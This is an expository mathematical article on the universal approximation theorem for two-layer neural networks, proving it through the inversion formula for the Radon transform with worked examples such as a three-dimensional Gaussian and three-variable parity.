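# Universal approximation by two-layer neural networks and its proof by Radon inversion

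## What does the universal approximation theorem say?

A two-layer neural network is a function that adds up many copies of one simple function of a single variable, each applied to its own weighted sum of the inputs. The universal approximation theorem is the result that such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Several researchers proved versions of it at the end of the 1980s. Neural networks had already done well on a range of practical tasks, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* whether those successes reflected a deep capability or were "merely flukes". Every block of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, still contains a two-layer network (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

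### The network and its activation function

Let the input x be a point with d real coordinates. The network computes

g(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x − b_1) + a_2 σ(w_2·x − b_2) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x − b_N) + c.

Each term except the constant c comes from one hidden unit. Unit k multiplies the coordinates of x by its inner weights w_k and adds the products to get w_k·x. It then subtracts a threshold b_k and applies the activation function σ, which is the same for every unit. The output layer multiplies each unit's result by an output weight a_k and adds everything up. The constant is a convenience, since a unit with w_k = 0 also has constant output. The number of hidden units, N, is the width. The designer fixes σ in advance, but the width, weights and thresholds remain free. Many researchers in the 1980s and 1990s called this a "three-layer network" because they counted the inputs as a layer.

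The oldest activation function is the step, H(t), which equals 1 for t ≥ 0 and 0 for t < 0. A step unit therefore divides its inputs into two half-spaces separated by the boundary w·x = b. A sigmoid is any function that tends to 0 as t → −∞ and to 1 as t → ∞. The standard example is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises smoothly instead of jumping. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(t, 0), which equals 0 for negative t and t otherwise. Bandeira and colleagues describe it as the most popular choice in deep learning. Hutter notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that, for small positive η, both the rescaled sigmoid σ(t/η) and the difference [ReLU(t + η) − ReLU(t)]/η approximate the step.

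### The exact statement

"As close as desired" refers to the uniform error on a compact set K. For points with d coordinates, a compact set is one that is bounded and contains its boundary, such as the cube [0,1]^d. The uniform error is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| for x in K. Making it small is a stricter requirement than making the average error small, because a network with a small average error can still have large errors on a small part of K.

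Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem on the cube for every continuous sigmoid. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, proved it on an arbitrary compact set for activation functions that are continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant. With the quantifiers in order, the statement is this:

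> Fix a continuous sigmoid σ. For every compact set K, every continuous function f on K and every ε > 0, there is a two-layer network g with activation σ, width N, inner weights w_k, thresholds b_k, output weights a_k and a constant c such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

We choose the network after f and ε, so its width and weights may depend on both. No single width works for every function. For example, with one input and N step units, g has at most N + 1 flat pieces. The function cos((N + 1)πx) alternates between +1 and −1 at N + 2 points of [0,1], so two neighbouring points must lie on the same flat piece, and the error is at least 1 at one of them. Cybenko says explicitly that his result places no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

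Mathematicians express the theorem by saying that two-layer networks are dense in the continuous functions on K. This means that for every continuous function on K and every positive error, some network is within that error of the function. The rational numbers are dense in the real numbers in the same sense. They come as close to √2 as one likes, but none equals it, and networks generally can't equal the function they approximate either. As Funahashi points out, a finite sum of logistic units is an analytic function (one that a power series describes near every point). The function |x| has a corner at zero, so no finite logistic network equals it on [−1, 1], although networks of growing width approach it as closely as one likes.

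Some of the theorem's restrictions are easy to relax. A function with several outputs can be approximated by using a separate network for each output in parallel. Many activation functions besides sigmoids also work, including the ReLU, but polynomials do not. The restriction to a compact domain is harder to remove. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) gives the example of the sine function, which no finite ReLU network can closely approximate on the whole real line.

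Continuity of f also matters, because a network with continuous units cannot approximate a jump with small uniform error. In classification the target is a label that jumps at the border between classes, so Cybenko allows errors on a small part of the cube. For any division of the cube into finitely many measurable classes (measurability is a technical condition that practical examples meet) and any ε, some network lies within ε of the correct label everywhere except on a set of volume less than ε. When the task is to recognise a single closed region, any mistakes lie outside the region but within distance ε of it. Hornik and colleagues cover every measurable function, with a weaker notion of closeness. Given a probability distribution over inputs, some network has an error above ε with probability less than ε.

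### One input: a staircase

The proof for a single input is short enough to give in full, and it shows where to place the units. Suppose f on [0,1] has slope at most L, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. If we cut the interval into N equal pieces and replace f on each piece by its value at the midpoint, we get a staircase with N levels. Every point of a piece lies within 1/(2N) of the midpoint, so the error is at most L/(2N).

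The staircase is already a two-layer network with step units. Start from the constant f(1/(2N)), the first level. At each interior cut k/N, for k = 1, …, N − 1, add the unit

[f((k + ½)/N) − f((k − ½)/N)] · H(x − k/N).

The output weight of the neuron at each cut is the new level minus the old one. The neuron contributes nothing to the left of the cut, and from the cut onwards it raises or lowers the sum to the next level. At any x, the differences from all cuts up to x telescope to the value of f at the midpoint of the piece containing x.

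For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the condition 1/(2N) ≤ 0.01 gives N = 50 levels, which take the constant and 49 units. Telgarsky's version of the argument uses the value at the left end of each piece and needs 100 units. N levels cannot guarantee a worst-case error below L/(2N) for every such f. If f(x) = Lx, at least one level covers a stretch of length 1/N or more, and f changes by at least L/N over that stretch, so any constant is off by at least L/(2N) somewhere on it. *Construction of Neural Nets Using the Radon Transform* (Carroll and Dickinson, 1989) bounds the mean-square error of the midpoint staircase by L²/(12N²). With 50 levels and L = 1, the root-mean-square error is then below 0.006, compared with a worst-case error of 0.01.

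The argument also works without a bound on the slope. A continuous function on [0,1] is uniformly continuous, which means that for each ε there is a distance δ such that f changes by at most ε between any two points less than δ apart. Pieces shorter than δ are therefore enough, and N depends on f through δ. N can be large for a function such as √x, whose slope is infinite at zero. With equal pieces and midpoint values, an error of 0.01 takes 5,000 levels, nearly all of them on the flatter part of the curve, where far fewer would be enough. Telgarsky remarks that a more careful proof adds a step only when one is needed. If the levels are equally spaced in height, with jumps at the points (k/50)², then 50 of them reach the same precision for √x, because the function rises by 1 in total and each level can cover a rise of 0.02.

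To pass from steps to a continuous sigmoid, we replace H(x − k/N) with σ(s(x − k/N)), where s is large, so the inner weights are large too. A continuous σ is never uniformly close to a step, because it must pass through ½ on its way up. The approximation still works because f changes little across a jump. Near the cut k/N, both adjoining levels lie within about L/(2N) of f(x), and so does every value between them. A steep rising sigmoid moves from one level to the other within that band, while all the other units are already close to 0 or 1. With s large enough, the error therefore exceeds L/(2N) by an arbitrarily small amount. Hornik and colleagues use the same method to approximate one continuous rising sigmoid with copies of another. They add Q − 1 copies of height 1/Q, with Q larger than 2/ε, each steep enough that, before scaling, it is within ε/(2Q) of 0 or 1 outside its own short interval.

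### Several inputs: ridge functions

In one dimension, two units can change the network's output on a single interval without changing it elsewhere. The difference H(x − p) − H(x − q) equals 1 between p and q and 0 elsewhere, so two units can make a block of any width at any position. Adding blocks of suitable heights gives the staircase.

In two or more dimensions, a single unit has no location in this sense. The value of σ(w·x − b) depends on x only through w·x, so it is constant on every hyperplane perpendicular to w (a line in the plane, an ordinary plane in space). A ridge function is a function of the form r(ω·x), where ω is a fixed direction and r is any function of one variable. Its graph over the plane looks like a corrugated roof, with profile r in the direction ω and constant height along each ridge. Every hidden unit is a ridge function. As Telgarsky stresses, a step unit can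 adjust the output near one point only by changing it over an entire half-space. Two opposite steps with parallel boundaries now produce an infinite strip instead of the block they produced on the line.

Suppose we want to build a bump at the origin of the plane using only strips of height 1. Two strips that cross at right angles add up to 2 on the square where they overlap, but also to 1 along four arms that extend to infinity. A second hidden layer could remove the arms with a unit that fires only when the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only on the square. Telgarsky's elementary proof for several inputs works this way, and Cybenko's earlier work, a 1988 technical report, also concerned two hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer can only add the strips together, so it cannot apply this second threshold.

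Adding strips in more directions helps up to a point. If we average strips of half-width h through the origin over all directions, the average is 1 at the origin. At a distance r greater than h, it is the fraction of strips that cover the point, (2/π)·arcsin(h/r). This is about 0.064 at r = 10h and falls off only as 1/r for large r. Adding more directions makes this tail smoother but not lower. Lowering it requires negative output weights that give each strip negative flanks, placed so that positive and negative contributions cancel away from the origin but leave the peak. The network therefore forms a local bump through cancellation among many units that each extend across the whole plane.

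This difficulty can be separated from the choice of activation function. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) split the task into two. They first approximate f within ε/2 by a sum of m ridge functions r_i(ω_i·x), whose profiles r_i may be any continuous functions of one variable. They then approximate each profile within ε/(2m) by a one-input network, so that the m errors together add at most another ε/2. The staircase can serve as this one-input network. A step H(t − b) in the variable t = ω_i·x is the hidden unit H(ω_i·x − b), so the staircase for r_i becomes a group of units that share the inner weights ω_i. It remains to find the directions and the profiles, which Leshno and colleagues judged the harder part.

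### Who proved it

Hutter credits the first proof of a version of the theorem to L. Schwartz in 1944. In the neural network literature, the first result came from Irie and Miyake, who in 1988 represented functions by an integral over infinitely many hidden units. Four papers in 1989 dealt with finite networks, and their methods differ so much that *Representation of Functions by Superpositions of a Step or Sigmoid Function* (Ito, 1991) opens by comparing them. Funahashi replaced Irie and Miyake's integral with a finite sum, in a manuscript that reached its journal in May 1988, some months before those of Hornik and colleagues and of Cybenko. Hornik and colleagues applied the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a general criterion for density, to sums of cosines. Cybenko argued by contradiction from the Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems of functional analysis. Carroll and Dickinson discretised the inverse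 Radon transform, the formula that recovers a function from its integrals over hyperplanes and underlies CT imaging. Ito used the same formula in 1991 to approximate rapidly decaying functions on the whole of space, with steps or sigmoids that he did not need to steepen. In 1993, Leshno and colleagues used the reduction to one variable to prove that, among piecewise continuous and locally bounded activation functions, the theorem holds for exactly the non-polynomial ones.

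## How is a function recovered from its integrals over hyperplanes?

To build a two-layer network for a function f of several inputs, we still need the directions and profiles of ridge functions that add up to f. The inversion formula for the Radon transform uses every direction and computes the profile for each one from the integrals of f over the hyperplanes perpendicular to it. Johann Radon published the formula in 1917 for purely mathematical reasons. Helgason notes in *Radon Transform* that the physicist H. A. Lorentz had proved the three-dimensional case before 1906.

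### The transform and the CT scanner

Let ω be a unit vector and t a real number. The hyperplane ω·x = t is perpendicular to ω and lies at signed distance t from the origin. The Radon transform of f assigns to each pair (ω, t) the integral of f over that hyperplane:

Rf(ω, t) = ∫_{ω·x = t} f(x) dm(x).

Here dm is (d − 1)-dimensional volume, which is length when d = 2 and area when d = 3. The equations ω·x = t and (−ω)·x = −t describe the same hyperplane, so Rf(−ω, −t) = Rf(ω, t), which means Rf is even. Each hyperplane corresponds to two pairs (ω, t), and this will produce a factor of ½ later.

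When d = 2 the hyperplanes are lines, and a CT scanner measures exactly these line integrals. Beckmann (2023), in *Computer Tomography*, derives this from the physics of the beam. Over a short stretch Δx, the material at x removes a fraction f(x)Δx of the X-ray photons, where f is the attenuation coefficient that the scanner is meant to map. Adding up the losses from source to detector gives

log(I_source / I_detector) = integral of f along the line,

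where I is the intensity of the beam. If 5% of the photons reach the detector, the integral is log 20, or about 3.0. (The calculation assumes that all photons have the same energy. Real beams contain a mixture, which causes some artefacts in the images.) The first scanners slid one source and one detector across the patient, which varies t while ω stays fixed. They then turned the pair to a new angle and slid it across again. Allan Cormack reinvented Radon's transform for this purpose in 1963, and he shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in medicine with Godfrey Hounsfield, who built a medical scanner independently.

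### Why plain backprojection blurs

A natural way to estimate f at a point x is to add up the measurements from all the hyperplanes through x. The one perpendicular to ω has offset t = ω·x. For any function g of direction and offset, we therefore define the backprojection, or dual Radon transform, as

R*g(x) = ∫ g(ω, ω·x) dω,

where the integral runs over all unit vectors and dω is surface area on the unit sphere (angle, when d = 2). In a scanner, this amounts to smearing each measured number back along the line that it came from and adding up the smears.

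The result is a blurred version of f. To see why in the plane, use polar coordinates centred at x. Every other point y lies on exactly one line through x, but the lines crowd together near x and spread apart further out. The area element is dy = s ds dφ, with s = |x − y|, whereas integrating along the lines uses only ds dφ. Backprojection thus counts each point y with an extra weight 1/s:

R*Rf(x) = 2 ∫ f(y)/|x − y| dy.

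The factor of 2 appears because ω and −ω give the same line. Suppose f equals 1 on the unit disc and 0 elsewhere. Then R*Rf is 4π at the centre and about 0.63 at distance 10, which is 5% of the central value even though f is zero there. The same slow 1/r decay appeared when we averaged strips over all directions. Helgason shows that the weight is proportional to 1/|x − y| in every dimension two or higher, so to get a sharper image we must correct Rf before applying R*.

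### The derivation

The correction comes from the Fourier transform,

f̂(ξ) = ∫ f(x) e^(−iξ·x) dx,

which measures how strongly f contains the wave e^(iξ·x) = cos(ξ·x) + i sin(ξ·x). The length of ξ is the frequency of the wave. The Fourier inversion theorem rebuilds f from its waves:

f(x) = (2π)^(−d) ∫ f̂(ξ) e^(iξ·x) dξ.

Each wave depends on x only through ξ·x, so it is a complex-valued ridge function. Therefore f is already a combination of ridge functions, one for each vector ξ. In the rest of the derivation, we combine all the waves that share a direction into one profile and express that profile in terms of Rf.

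The link between the two transforms is the Fourier slice theorem. Take ξ = rω, with ω a unit vector and r a real number, and integrate over space one hyperplane ω·x = t at a time. The factor e^(−irω·x) has the constant value e^(−irt) on each hyperplane, so it comes out of the inner integral, and what remains inside is Rf(ω, t). Hence

f̂(rω) = ∫ Rf(ω, t) e^(−irt) dt.

The d-dimensional Fourier transform of f, restricted to the line through the origin in direction ω, is the one-dimensional Fourier transform of Rf(ω, ·). *An Introduction to X-ray tomography and Radon Transforms* (Quinto, 2021) proves a more general version by the same argument, with any bounded function of ω·x in place of the complex exponential. The theorem implies that the integrals determine an integrable function f except possibly on a set of volume zero, because two integrable functions with the same Radon transform also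 have the same Fourier transform.

Now write the inversion theorem in polar coordinates, with ξ = rω and r > 0. A narrow cone of directions dω cuts a patch of area r^(d−1) dω from the sphere of radius r, so dξ = r^(d−1) dr dω, and

f(x) = (2π)^(−d) ∫ ∫_0^∞ f̂(rω) e^(irω·x) r^(d−1) dr dω.

The power of r enters here for a purely geometric reason. Lines through the origin of frequency space are dense near the centre and sparse far out, and the factor r^(d−1) compensates for this. The uneven density is the counterpart of the crowding that caused the blur.

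We would like r to run over the whole real line, so that the inner integral becomes an ordinary one-dimensional inverse Fourier transform. Replacing ω by −ω doesn't change the integral over the sphere. It turns the inner integral into one over negative r, with |r|^(d−1) as the weight. Averaging the two versions gives

f(x) = ½ (2π)^(−d) ∫ ∫_{−∞}^{∞} |r|^(d−1) f̂(rω) e^(irω·x) dr dω.

By the slice theorem, f̂(rω) is the Fourier transform of Rf(ω, ·) in the variable t. The inner integral multiplies that transform by |r|^(d−1) and then inverts it at t = ω·x, apart from a factor 2π. Differentiating a function twice and changing the sign multiplies its Fourier transform by r². Multiplication by |r|^(d−1) is therefore the (d − 1)/2 power of this operation, and we write it as (−∂_t²)^((d−1)/2). We can now read off the inversion formula:

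> f(x) = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)) · ∫ [(−∂_t²)^((d−1)/2) Rf](ω, ω·x) dω.

For d = 1, the hyperplanes are single points, the sphere consists of ω = 1 and ω = −1, and the filter is the identity. The formula then reduces to f(x) = ½[f(x) + f(x)], where the ½ corrects for counting f(x) twice, once for each ω.

The procedure is called filtered backprojection: filter the data in t, then backproject. If h(ω, t) denotes the filtered data, including the constant in front, the formula becomes

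f(x) = ∫ h(ω, ω·x) dω.

For each fixed ω, the integrand is a ridge function with profile h(ω, ·), which a group of hidden units can approximate. The integral must cover all directions because, for any finite set of directions, some non-zero functions integrate to zero over every hyperplane perpendicular to one of them.

The filter strengthens high frequencies, because |r|^(d−1) grows with frequency. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (Sahs, Pyle and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula but mistakenly describes the filter as low-pass. In practice, the filter amplifies the noise in measured data. Quinto describes the usual remedy, which is to replace |r| by a function that is zero above some cut-off frequency. A sharp cut-off makes the filter oscillate too much, so engineers tried various smoother cut-offs.

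We can also backproject first and filter afterwards. The filter is then (−Δ)^((d−1)/2), where the Laplacian Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in the d coordinates. Unser (2023), in *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform*, identifies this filter, multiplied by 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)), as the inverse of the blurring operator R*R. We can check this in three dimensions, where the blurred function R*Rf(x) is 2π ∫ f(y)/|x − y| dy, which is proportional to the electrostatic potential of a charge with density f. The Laplacian of 1/|x| is −4π times a unit point charge at the origin, so applying −Δ/(8π²) to the blurred function returns f.

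### A Gaussian in three dimensions

Ito works through an example in which every step has a closed form. In it, d = 3 and f(x) = exp(−a²|x|²/2), a bump at the origin whose width is proportional to 1/a.

A point on the plane ω·x = t has the form tω + y, with y perpendicular to ω, and |x|² = t² + |y|². The exponential splits into a factor exp(−a²t²/2), which is constant on the plane, and a two-dimensional Gaussian in y with integral 2π/a². Therefore

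Rf(ω, t) = (2π/a²) exp(−a²t²/2).

For d = 3 the filter, with its constant, is −(1/(8π²)) ∂_t². The second derivative of exp(−a²t²/2) is (a⁴t² − a²) exp(−a²t²/2), so the filtered function is

h(t) = (1 − a²t²) exp(−a²t²/2)/(4π).

The function h doesn't depend on ω, because f is radially symmetric. Every plane through x = 0 has offset 0, where h equals 1/(4π). The unit sphere has area 4π, so integrating h over it gives 1, which is f(0).

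For a general x, let ρ = |x| and write ω·x = ρs, where s is the cosine of the angle between ω and x. Archimedes showed that the area of a band on a sphere between two parallel planes depends only on the distance between the planes. On the unit sphere, the directions with cosine between s and s + ds have area 2π ds. So

∫ h(ω·x) dω = ½ ∫_{−1}^{1} (1 − a²ρ²s²) exp(−a²ρ²s²/2) ds.

The integrand is the derivative of s·exp(−a²ρ²s²/2) with respect to s, so its integral from −1 to 1 is 2 exp(−a²ρ²/2). Half of that is exp(−a²|x|²/2), as required.

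The profile h is positive for |t| < 1/a and negative beyond, so it has the negative flanks needed for the strips. Its minima, at t = ±√3/a, are about −0.45 times its peak value. The areas above and below the axis are equal because the filter removes frequency zero.

Comparing the backprojections of h and the unfiltered data Rf at distance ρ = 5/a shows the effect of the flanks. The backprojection of Rf, scaled to equal 1 at the origin, is 0.25 there. In the backprojection of h, the contributions cancel almost completely, leaving f, which is about 0.000004.

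### Odd and even dimensions

When d is odd, the filter is an ordinary derivative of order d − 1, with a minus sign if (d − 1)/2 is odd. A derivative at t depends only on values arbitrarily close to t, so to find f at x we need only the integrals over hyperplanes that pass through x or very near it.

When d is even, |r|^(d−1) is not a polynomial in r. It equals r^(d−1) times the sign of r, and no derivative can produce the sign. The missing operation is the Hilbert transform,

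Hg(t) = (1/π) ∫ g(s)/(t − s) ds,

in which we leave out a small symmetric interval around s = t and let it shrink to nothing. It multiplies the Fourier transform by −i times the sign of r. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, write the filter for even d as (H∂_t)^(d−1), which for d = 2 is the derivative followed by one Hilbert transform. The Hilbert transform takes in every offset s, so the filtered value at t depends on hyperplanes far from t. Their influence does fade. In the version of the formula that Ito uses for even d, an offset at distance u from t has a weight proportional to u^(−d).

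A ball and a disc of radius 1 show the difference. Let f equal 1 on the ball in three dimensions and 0 outside. A plane at offset t cuts the ball in a disc of area π(1 − t²). Filtering gives 1/(4π) for |t| < 1 and zero for |t| > 1, so a plane that misses the ball contributes nothing. At t = ±1 the slope of Rf jumps by 2π, and the second derivative in the filter turns each jump into an infinitely narrow spike of area −1/(4π). At a point outside the ball, at distance ρ from the centre, the constant part integrates to 1/ρ and the spikes to −1/ρ, so they cancel.

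For the disc in the plane, Rf(ω, t) is the length of the chord, 2√(1 − t²). The filtered function is again constant for |t| < 1, with value 1/(2π), but outside it equals

(1/(2π)) · (1 − |t|/√(t² − 1)).

The line at offset t = 2 misses the disc by a full radius, and nearby lines miss it too, so Rf is zero near t = 2. The filtered value at t = 2 is still about −0.15 times its value for lines that cross the disc. For the same reason, an exact CT image of one organ in a two-dimensional slice also requires integrals along lines that miss the organ.

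### Which functions the formula covers

Slicing space into hyperplanes requires f to be integrable, and Fourier inversion also requires f̂ to be integrable. In polar coordinates, the second condition is that |r|^(d−1) f̂(rω) is integrable over r and ω, so the filter adds no further condition. Schwartz functions, such as the Gaussian, meet both requirements. They are smooth, and they and all their derivatives decay faster than any power of 1/|x|.

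Helgason proves the version with the Laplacian for every smooth f that decays at least as fast as |x|^(−N) for some N > d. The decay condition can't be dropped in general. He cites Zalcman's example of a smooth, non-zero function on the plane that falls off like |x|^(−2) along each line. Its integral over every line is zero, so no formula could recover it from its line integrals.

Roughness causes less trouble for the inversion than slow decay does. The ball violates the second requirement because its Fourier transform is not integrable, and its filtered transform contains spikes that are not ordinary functions. The backprojection still gave the right values inside and outside the ball.

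The universal approximation theorem concerns continuous functions on a compact set K, and these functions may be too rough for the inversion formula. But for every continuous function f on K and every ε > 0, there is a smooth function g that stays within ε/2 of f on K and vanishes outside some larger ball. Since g is a Schwartz function, we can apply the formula to g and allow the network an error of ε/2 in approximating it.

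## How does the inversion formula produce a network?

The inversion formula f(x) = ∫ h(ω, ω·x) dω writes f as an integral of ridge functions, and a two-layer network is a finite sum of ridge functions. Carroll and Dickinson built their proof on this resemblance. If we keep only n directions ω_1, …, ω_n, the integral becomes

f(x) ≈ v_1 h(ω_1, ω_1·x) + … + v_n h(ω_n, ω_n·x),

where v_i is the area of the part of the sphere that ω_i stands for. A one-input network can approximate each profile, so the finished network consists of n blocks of hidden units, one block for each direction.

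Conversely, we can read any two-layer network as a discretised backprojection in which each block has a single unit. Carroll and Dickinson remark that ordinary networks are of this kind, with many directions and a very crude profile for each.

### The proof

Let f be continuous on a compact set K. As the previous section explained, we can replace f with a smooth function that vanishes outside some ball, with a small uniform error. From here on, f is that smooth function, and r is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains K.

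We first choose the directions. Since h(−ω, −t) = h(ω, t), opposite directions contribute equally, so half the sphere is enough if we double the weights. Carroll and Dickinson describe the half-sphere by d − 1 angles, each with a range of length π, and cut every range into k equal parts. This gives k^(d−1) cells, and the centre of each cell supplies one direction. Two directions in the same cell are at most π√(d−1)/k apart. Suppose that moving ω by a small distance s changes h(ω, ω·x) by at most Ms, for every x in the ball. The sum over the chosen directions then differs from f(x) by at most

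A · M · π√(d−1)/k,

where A is the area of the whole unit sphere. The error therefore goes to zero as k grows.

M has two sources, because turning ω both changes the profile h(ω, ·) and shifts the offset ω·x at which we read it, by up to rs. *Synthesis of Feedforward Networks in Supremum Error Bound* (Ciesielski, Sacha and Cios, 2000) corrected Carroll and Dickinson's original bound to nearly this form. However, the constant printed there contains only the derivative in ω at a fixed offset. Read literally, it would make the error zero for every radially symmetric function, whatever the number of directions.

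For example, the error is not zero for the three-dimensional Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2). At distance 2 from the origin on the polar axis, the axis from which the first angle is measured, the true value is 0.135. The sum gives 0.277 with k = 3 (9 directions) and 0.133 with k = 9 (81 directions). The bound for 81 directions on the ball of radius 2 is about 1.4, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Carroll and Dickinson call their bound "quite loose".

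No finite set of directions works for every function, because some non-zero functions have a zero profile in every one of them. This doesn't contradict the proof, since we choose k after f. The bound also implies that if a non-zero function has a zero profile in every direction of a fine grid, its M must be very large, so its profiles must change rapidly from one direction to the next.

The second step replaces the profiles. On the interval [−r, r], let L be a bound on the slope of every h(ω_i, ·). A staircase with m levels stays within Lr/m of the profile. The weights v_i add up to A, so all the staircases together cause an error of at most ALr/m, however many directions there are. Sufficiently steep continuous sigmoids can then replace the steps with an arbitrarily small further error, as in the one-input case. The total error is at most

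A · M · π√(d−1)/k + ALr/m + (as little as we like),

and the network has fewer than m·k^(d−1) units. Choosing k and m large enough proves the universal approximation theorem.

To halve both main terms, we must double k and m, which multiplies the width N by 2^d. Ciesielski and colleagues therefore obtain a uniform error proportional to N^(−1/d) from this construction.

### Square-integrable functions and explicit weights

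Carroll and Dickinson measured the error by its mean square instead of its maximum. An error e(t) in one profile becomes the same error on the whole slice of the ball at offset t. No slice is larger than the one through the centre, whose (d − 1)-dimensional volume we call V. Hence

∫_ball e(ω·x)² dx ≤ V ∫ e(t)² dt,

and a small mean-square error in one variable stays small in d variables. This lets the theorem cover functions with jumps. Given a square-integrable f that vanishes outside a compact set, they approximate it in mean square by a smooth function. They allow a third of the error for this, a third for the directions and a third for the profiles.

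Cybenko cited Carroll and Dickinson's work as a constructive demonstration, in contrast to his own proof by contradiction. Ciesielski and colleagues object that one part only shows existence, because it makes the sigmoids steep enough without saying how steep that is. Their own version gives every weight for units with activation tanh, a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. For an increasing profile with total rise D, they divide the rise into m equal heights and assign one unit to each. Each unit's argument runs from −q to q on the interval where the profile climbs through that unit's height, with q chosen so that tanh q = 1 − 1/(2m). The error is less than 3D/m. With 50 units, q is about 2.65 and the error is below 6% of the rise, so the weights can be moderate where the profile is gentle.

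A profile that goes both up and down is the difference of two increasing functions. If its total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls) is T, m units in total can approximate it with an error below 6T/m.

Both constructions require the integrals of f over hyperplanes, so they design a network for a known function rather than learning one from examples. Carroll and Dickinson do, however, suggest using the result as a starting point for a learning algorithm. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) applies the same inversion argument to another architecture, in which the input's position relative to certain hyperplanes determines which weights a neuron uses. In practice, two such layers were not effective with more than one input.

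### Three-variable parity with twelve units

The parity of three inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Carroll and Dickinson turned parity into a smooth function by placing a Gaussian peak exp(−|x − v|²) at each corner v of the cube with coordinates ±1, with a positive or negative sign according to the corner's parity. The function's filtered profile in any direction is a sum of eight shifted copies of a single Gaussian's filtered profile, with the same signs, so it has a closed form.

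They took k = 3, which gives nine directions. The smoothed parity function changes sign whenever one coordinate changes sign. If ω has a zero coordinate, the contributions from the two sides therefore cancel and the whole profile is zero. This removes five of the nine directions. The remaining four are mirror images of (1/4, √3/4, √3/2), and they all have the same profile except for its sign. A three-dimensional design problem has become the approximation of one function of one variable. With the sigmoid s(t) = 2/(1 + e^(−t)) − 1, Carroll and Dickinson approximated the profile by

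0.22 s(3t − 3.2) + 0.22 s(3t + 3.2) − 0.32 s(3t),

adjusting only these numbers by trial.

The network had 12 units, in four blocks of three. Its mean squared error was about 0.013, for a function with a mean square of 0.13, so the typical error was a little under a third of the function's typical value. The network had a clear sign in each octant and was zero on the boundaries between octants. Replacing the three sigmoids with the exact profile only reduced the error to 0.011. Even unlimited units in the same four directions would have removed only about 15% of the error, so the number of directions was the main limit on accuracy.

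### An exact network with infinitely many units

Carroll and Dickinson discretise the directions first and introduce the steps afterwards. Ito reversed the order, so that the steps enter while the formula is still exact. For each ω, the profile h(ω, ·) tends to zero at −∞. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

h(ω, s) = ∫_{−∞}^{s} ∂_t h(ω, t) dt = ∫ H(s − t) ∂_t h(ω, t) dt.

The factor H(s − t) equals 1 for offsets up to s and 0 beyond, so it does the work of the upper limit. Setting s = ω·x and integrating over all directions gives

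> f(x) = ∫∫ g(ω, t) H(ω·x − t) dt dω, with g = ∂_t h.

This formula holds at every x in R^d for every Schwartz function f. The right-hand side is a two-layer network with one step unit for each pair (ω, t), and the density g takes the place of the output weights. We call such a formula an integral representation. Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2024), in *A unified Fourier slice method to derive ridgelet transform*, define integral representations for general activation functions and point out that they include finite networks. If the density consists of N point masses, with mass a_k at the k-th point, the integral reduces to a sum of N units.

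With one input, the two directions ω = 1 and ω = −1 combine to give f(x) = ∫ f′(t) H(x − t) dt. The staircase discretises this formula, because each of its output weights is a small increment of f, roughly the slope times the spacing between cuts.

We will use three properties of g. First, its integral over t is zero for each ω because h vanishes at both ends, so the contributions of a direction cancel once x has passed all the thresholds in that direction. Second, g(−ω, −t) = −g(ω, t). The units at (ω, t) and (−ω, −t) switch at the same hyperplane from opposite sides, so we can merge them into one unit with twice the weight. Third, |g| falls off at least as fast as |t|^(−(d+1)), so the total weight ∫∫ |g| dt dω is finite.

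For odd d, Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt (2007), in *A Sobolev-type upper bound for rates of approximation*, use a more direct formula for g, in which g(ω, t) is a constant times the integral, over the hyperplane ω·x = t, of the d-th derivative of f in direction ω. This formula requires only that f have d continuous derivatives, that those of order d decay slightly faster than |x|^(−(d+1)), and that the lower-order ones tend to zero.

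If a function is discontinuous, the total weight of Ito's density can be infinite. This happens for the function that equals 1 on a three-dimensional ball and 0 outside, because h itself contains infinitely narrow spikes and the density contains their derivatives.

### The density and total weight of the Gaussian

For f(x) = exp(−a²|x|²/2) in three dimensions, we found the profile h(t) = (1 − a²t²) exp(−a²t²/2)/(4π). Differentiating it gives Ito's density,

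g(t) = (a⁴t³ − 3a²t) exp(−a²t²/2)/(4π),

which is the same for every direction. It changes sign at t = 0 and t = ±√3/a. As t increases from −∞, the weights are negative, then positive up to t = 0, then negative, and finally positive again. The first group makes the negative flank of the profile, the second raises it to the peak, and the other two mirror them.

To find the total weight, we integrate |g| over t and multiply by the area of the sphere, 4π. The substitution u = at removes a:

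∫∫ |g| dt dω = ∫ |u³ − 3u| exp(−u²/2) du.

An antiderivative of (u³ − 3u) exp(−u²/2) is (1 − u²) exp(−u²/2). This function falls from 1 at u = 0 to −2e^(−3/2) at u = √3, and then rises to 0 as u → ∞. The two stretches contribute 1 + 2e^(−3/2) and 2e^(−3/2), and negative u contributes the same again. The total weight is therefore

2(1 + 4e^(−3/2)) ≈ 3.79.

It doesn't depend on a, so it is no larger for a narrow bump than for a wide one. This is because shrinking the bump only moves the thresholds closer together, and a step is equally steep at every scale.

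The calculation adds up the rises and falls of the profile. Kainen and colleagues prove that, in general for odd d, the total weight is the total variation of h(ω, ·), integrated over all directions. The Gaussian's total weight is 2 when d = 1 and about 4.94 when d = 5. They show that it never exceeds (2πd)^(3/4) for odd d, so it grows slowly with the number of inputs.

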